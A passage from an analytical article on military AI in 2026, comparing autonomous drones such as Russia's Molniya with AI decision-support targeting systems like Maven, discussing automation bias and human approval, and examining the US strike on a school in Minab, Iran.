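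When Ukraine jams these drones, their standard program keeps them searching for their target until they run out of fuel, while a different program makes them strike anywhere, according to Skuratov's summary of an explanation by Serhii Beskrestnov. Beskrestnov, known as Flash, is a military technology specialist who advises President Zelensky. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports the same warning and adds that electronic warfare can neither bring the drones down nor redirect them.

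A drone that keeps looking for one building that an officer chose is still attacking a target that a human selected. If it looks for any building of a certain type, it is an autonomous weapon. A drone that has lost its way and dives at whatever is below has not selected a target in any useful sense, though it may be the most dangerous of the three to people in the city.

Some drones over Kyiv may also have been flown remotely. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reported in October that Russia was using mesh networks to hit the city precisely with long-range drones that carry cameras. The drones in such a network relay signals for one another, which could keep an operator in contact with them far beyond the front line. A camera on a long-range drone is therefore poor evidence that the drone is autonomous.

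### How common are they?

Reports conflict on how widely Russia uses autonomous drones. On 3 July, three days before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, Beskrestnov said Russia had begun mass use of an autonomous Molniya there, according to Kostenko (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*. *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026), a sUAS News article that also promotes interceptor drones made by General Cherry, reports that Ukrainian forces first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June. But Meduza calls the system experimental and says that until then both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen. Both accounts could be true if "mass use" meant waves of drones against one city.

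Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in September that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived" (*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, 2026). She describes the drones that Russia and Ukraine have sent into combat as semi-autonomous, with AI that navigates, recognises targets and guides the drone to them. But she thinks it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on one battlefield within the next few years.

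McAuliffe is probably right, but a weapon can stop being rare without coming close to dominating a war. She was also writing before the attacks on Kyiv in December.

The incentives favour more autonomy. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN point out that a drone that finds its own targets can hunt moving vehicles far behind the front, which otherwise requires satellite links or a chain of relays. They say even a 25 percent error rate would not matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. At that rate, if errors are independent, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of two drones sent at the same target picks correctly. But 250 of every 1,000 drones would go for the wrong thing, and most of the harm from those errors would fall on people nearby, while the attacker would lose some cheap drones.

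### What "main" could mean

Fedorov said that drones account for over 95% of battlefield strikes and called for an "Army of Robots", Thomas reported in September (*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). The figure suggests that drones are important, but it doesn't prove that weapons, rather than planning software, are the main military AI.

But Fedorov was counting all drones, with or without AI, so his figure doesn't show how many used AI or chose their own targets. If one drone strike in a hundred came from a drone that chose its own target, autonomous weapons would account for just under 1 percent of all strikes. If half of the drone strikes used terminal guidance, AI would have steered about 48 percent of all strikes, but none of those drones would be an autonomous weapon.

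Fedorov's 95 percent can also include strikes that used decision-support software. A pilot may fly a drone at a vehicle that a colleague found on Delta, Ukraine's map-based command system. That strike counts toward both the 95 percent and the share of strikes influenced by software, so the two shares can add up to far more than 100 percent.

UNITED24 Media attributes nearly 30 percent of aerial kills to interceptor drones and reports success rates of up to 95 percent "with AI assistance", but the 30 percent has the same weakness as the previous figure because it covers all interceptors, however they are guided. A useful figure would separate remote piloting, terminal guidance and target choice. Meduza's description is the best guide to the proportions for now. It describes locking on to targets as common by the summer of 2026 and target choice as experimental.

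The answer also depends on what one counts:

- **Strikes influenced.** This favours decision support, because one platform can contribute to almost any attack, as Maven did to the 13,000 targets in Iran. It also gives the software full credit for strikes in which it did very little.
- **Units fielded.** Drones would win easily. Ukraine builds millions a year, while Maven is a single platform, so the count says more about how armies buy things than about AI.
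- **Users.** This also favours platforms like Maven. A drone that chooses its own targets needs somebody to launch it and nobody after that, so this measure would make the most autonomous weapons look the least important.
- **Money.** The computer that lets a Molniya recognise a propane tank costs a few hundred dollars, and the board for camera navigation costs about $100. Spending would therefore understate how far AI has spread among weapons.
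- **Deaths.** This is probably the measure that most people care about, and the hardest to apply. Investigators have attributed three civilian deaths to the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia. For comparison, UN monitors counted 372 civilians killed by all causes of the war in government-held Ukraine in October 2026 alone, according to Skuratov. Decision support may have contributed to far more deaths in Gaza, but nobody knows how many.

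## Does human approval make a decision-support system different from an autonomous weapon?

Human approval makes a decision-support system different from an autonomous weapon in practice when the person approving an attack has the time and information to refuse it. Otherwise the system can produce much the same result as an autonomous weapon, even though an officer approved the attack. Without a way to tell the two categories apart, nobody can say which is today's main military AI.

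### What the person in between changes

If the software in an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the weapon attacks the farmer unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it harms the farmer only if an officer believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore call the risk from autonomous weapons direct and the risk from decision support indirect.

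The safeguards differ too. With an autonomous weapon, much of the control comes before launch, when the army limits what types of target it may attack, for how long and over what area. Operators may also have a switch to stop it. Blanchard and Bruun think the safety of decision support depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

Human approval is also more specific with decision support. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon approves only a type of target, while an officer using decision support decides whether to attack one building or one person, and can ask who is likely to be there at the time. This matters for the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but someone still has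 to judge whether destroying a command post in its basement justifies killing them.

How much protection human approval adds depends on how many mistakes the reviewing officers catch. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If the officers catch 90 of the mistakes, ten wrong attacks go ahead. If they catch ten, 90 go ahead, which is not much better than the 100 that an autonomous weapon would carry out with the same targets.

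The number of targets also matters. Suppose staff working by hand attacked 100 targets, ten of them wrongly. If software then proposed many more targets, 100 of them mistaken, the same staff could catch 80 of the mistakes and still carry out 20 wrong attacks, twice as many as before.

American commanders distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous weapons by who makes the final decision. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters most is whether AI supports or controls the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another retired general, Joseph Votel, favours using AI to help select targets because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said during the war with Iran that "humans will always make final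 decisions on what to shoot", Newswav reported. Palantir, which makes Maven, has repeatedly said much the same about its software, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. The campaign group doubts that people really stay in control when they trust computers too much.

If human approval is the test, Lavender only supported attacks, because an officer approved each target, even if one officer reportedly spent just 20 seconds on each. The test helps establish who is formally responsible, but not how carefully officers checked the targets.

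A careful officer might make better decisions with good software than without it. The ICRC accepts that well-designed tools may reduce harm to civilians, and Blanchard and Bruun say software could, for example, map critical infrastructure and so improve estimates of the damage an attack would do. This possible benefit is a reason to regulate decision support differently from autonomous weapons, but it is little evidence of how armies have used the tools.

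### Where the two run together

The Patriot air-defence system shows how little may separate the two categories. It uses the same radar and missiles in manual mode and in auto-fire mode, in which it can engage targets without an operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that what a system does can depend on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the command it operates under, rather than on anything built into it.

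An army could therefore have more autonomous weapons within hours, without acquiring any more Patriots, by switching the mode of those it already owns. A count of equipment would miss this change, so a fair comparison would have to count uses. But the example applies best to systems that already have a weapon attached. An analyst's list of buildings, drawn up days before an attack, can't be switched into an autonomous weapon, because other people still have to plan and carry out the attack. Blanchard and Bruun suggest looking at whether a system connects to a weapon and at what point someone must authorise its next step, which seems more useful than arguing about labels.

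Automation bias can make a decision-support system work more like an autonomous weapon, even if its settings stay the same. Blanchard and Bruun warn that officers who trust the software over their own judgement can become passive approvers of its recommendations. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf similarly said on Democracy Now! that people are "prone to just accepting recommendations" without corroborating the evidence. She described targeting systems as chains of algorithms, each with its own flaws and each feeding the next. An officer who sees only the final recommendation may have no way to spot a mistake from early in the chain.

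Blanchard and Bruun note that the risks may come from design choices. For example, if a screen shows a confidence score but not the photographs and intercepted calls behind it, even a conscientious officer will have little to check.

There is good reason to expect automation bias in targeting, but very little public data on it. Armies don't seem to publish how often officers reject the software's proposals. Even that figure would be ambiguous, because a low rejection rate could mean either accurate software or careless officers. A better test would be to plant known mistakes in an exercise and count how many the officers catch.

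Time pressure makes the problem harder to fix. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants policymakers to act on military autonomy, concedes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that there is a serious case for military autonomy, because AI can process information faster than any human team can and so speed up decisions. But an officer who checked everything the software had done would lose much of the time it saved. Branka Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that judgement may become "procedural rather than reflective" as targeting speeds up.

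On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* announced, with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. The material submitted for that hearing included the +972 article on Lavender and the *New York Times* investigation of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. The commission therefore took up decision-support systems and autonomous weapons as parts of one problem. The witnesses' warning is expert opinion and does not establish how often human approval has failed.

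Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, wants states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules for it. In its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot argue that AI-driven targeting and autonomous weapons both threaten a body of law built around "moments of morally engaged human decision-making". They acknowledge that some states expect the technology to protect civilians, but reply that the pattern so far has been more attacks "with scant human evaluation".

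Moyes and Guyot don't treat decision-support systems and autonomous weapons as identical, though. For AI-driven targeting, they propose that software never be the primary basis for a life-and-death decision, that states disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results, and that people have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems. That last right would make little sense for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because the gun doesn't use personal data. Their argument supports regulating both kinds of system but doesn't require treating them as a single category.

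### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web that doesn't fit neatly into the category of decision-support system or autonomous weapon. The government announced it in May 2025 as a way to connect sensors and decision-makers to weapons across the armed forces. Its stated aim, quoted by the UK Defence Journal, is to "sense, understand, decide, act and assess faster than they can". Noah Sylvia's November 2026 RUSI paper, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, calls it a "targeting superstructure" and argues that its success depends on aligning organisations and trust as well as technology.

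Several projects would feed into it. According to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the army's Project Asgard is meant to help soldiers find and attack targets from much further away, and a prototype went to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. A navy project links ships with uncrewed and autonomous craft. An air force system called NEXUS passes information directly between aircraft and ground units.

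Like the Patriot, the web could operate in two modes, but across an entire army. It is decision support if an officer considers each target before a gun fires. If an officer only approves a rule in advance, and software then matches whatever the sensors find to the nearest gun, the sensors, software and gun together would act as an autonomous weapon.

One of the project's principles is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo" and must not constrain it, which suggests pressure to move faster. An earlier paper, RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, highlights this principle and recommends balancing speed against legal and ethical safeguards. Read literally, the principle is odd, because a legal check that can never slow an attack can't stop one either. A more charitable reading is that lawyers should get better tools so they can reach the same decisions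 sooner.

According to Computer Weekly, the Ministry of Defence's stated policy calls for human involvement in weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". Drone Wars UK calls the ministry's statements on AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", and its director, Chris Cole, argues that faster targeting weakens oversight and will lead to more civilian deaths. The charge of vagueness is fair, because "involvement" could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour or one who sets the limits in the morning and then watches a screen. It is also unclear whether a policy about weapons covers software that finds a target and passes it to a separate gun.

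### The school in Minab

The strike on a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, is the hardest test so far of what human approval achieves. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, apparently during an attack on a nearby military base.

The reported death tolls differ. Marijan gives at least 157, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 civilians in March, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175. Sources agree less on how many were children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates about 120, while Sgourdou (2026), summarising a CNN report for HuffPost Greece, writes of 168 schoolgirls. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International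 Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that at least 95 people were wounded.

The best-supported explanation is bad target data. According to Gizmodo, the *New York Times* reported in March that the military's investigation would probably blame outdated information. By Sgourdou's account, CNN reported in July that American personnel had ignored warnings about old database entries. According to The Decoder's summary, the *Los Angeles Times* described two central failures: the military missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and its computer systems did not share information with each other.

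These accounts are consistent, but all come from reporters describing an inquiry that the Pentagon had not published by July. A general from outside Central Command ran the inquiry. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, he submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike.

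The evidence that AI chose the school is much weaker. US forces certainly used AI in the campaign. Maven combined intelligence and suggested which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Central Command reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*. Olson also notes that Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours before.

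The reports on Maven and Claude describe a campaign of thousands of strikes and don't connect either system to the strike on the school, but many people put these facts together and concluded that AI had mistaken the school for a military target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who rejected that idea, and calls the early speculation wrong. That is too confident for an article that relied on unnamed sources and appeared in March, while the inquiry was still under way. Opinio Juris wrote in July that reporting indicated some role for AI in the operation. Maven may have carried the old entry from a database to a strike plan without doing anything that could fairly be called a mistake by AI.

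If Cooper is right that humans always make the final decision, then someone approved this attack, and the school was still hit. The Tomahawk wasn't an autonomous weapon, since people had chosen where it would go, but the strike was just as deadly as one by a weapon that selects its own target.

More time might not have helped, because an officer who checks a target against the same outdated database that produced it can review the entry at length and still find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the officer needed a second source, such as a recent satellite image or the analyst's note. The Decoder concludes that AI is supposed to close gaps like these, which is almost the opposite of the lesson a critic of AI would draw. Better-connected software might have shown the note to the right person, but it might also have spread the bad entry faster.

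In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that the responsibility lies with the military. Crootof groups Minab with the 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and the August 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military was misidentifying targets before it used Maven.

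Opinio Juris agrees that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, but gives the software a larger role. It argues that AI can amplify an army's existing failures and make them routine. Semafor makes the related point that automation could, in the worst case, make deadly errors at scale. Both arguments are plausible, but neither removes the Pentagon's responsibility, because people decided how fast to work and how often to update the database. Whether the pace of the campaign contributed to this strike depends on facts that only the inquiry could supply, such as when someone last checked the database entry and how long the officer who approved the target had to look at it.
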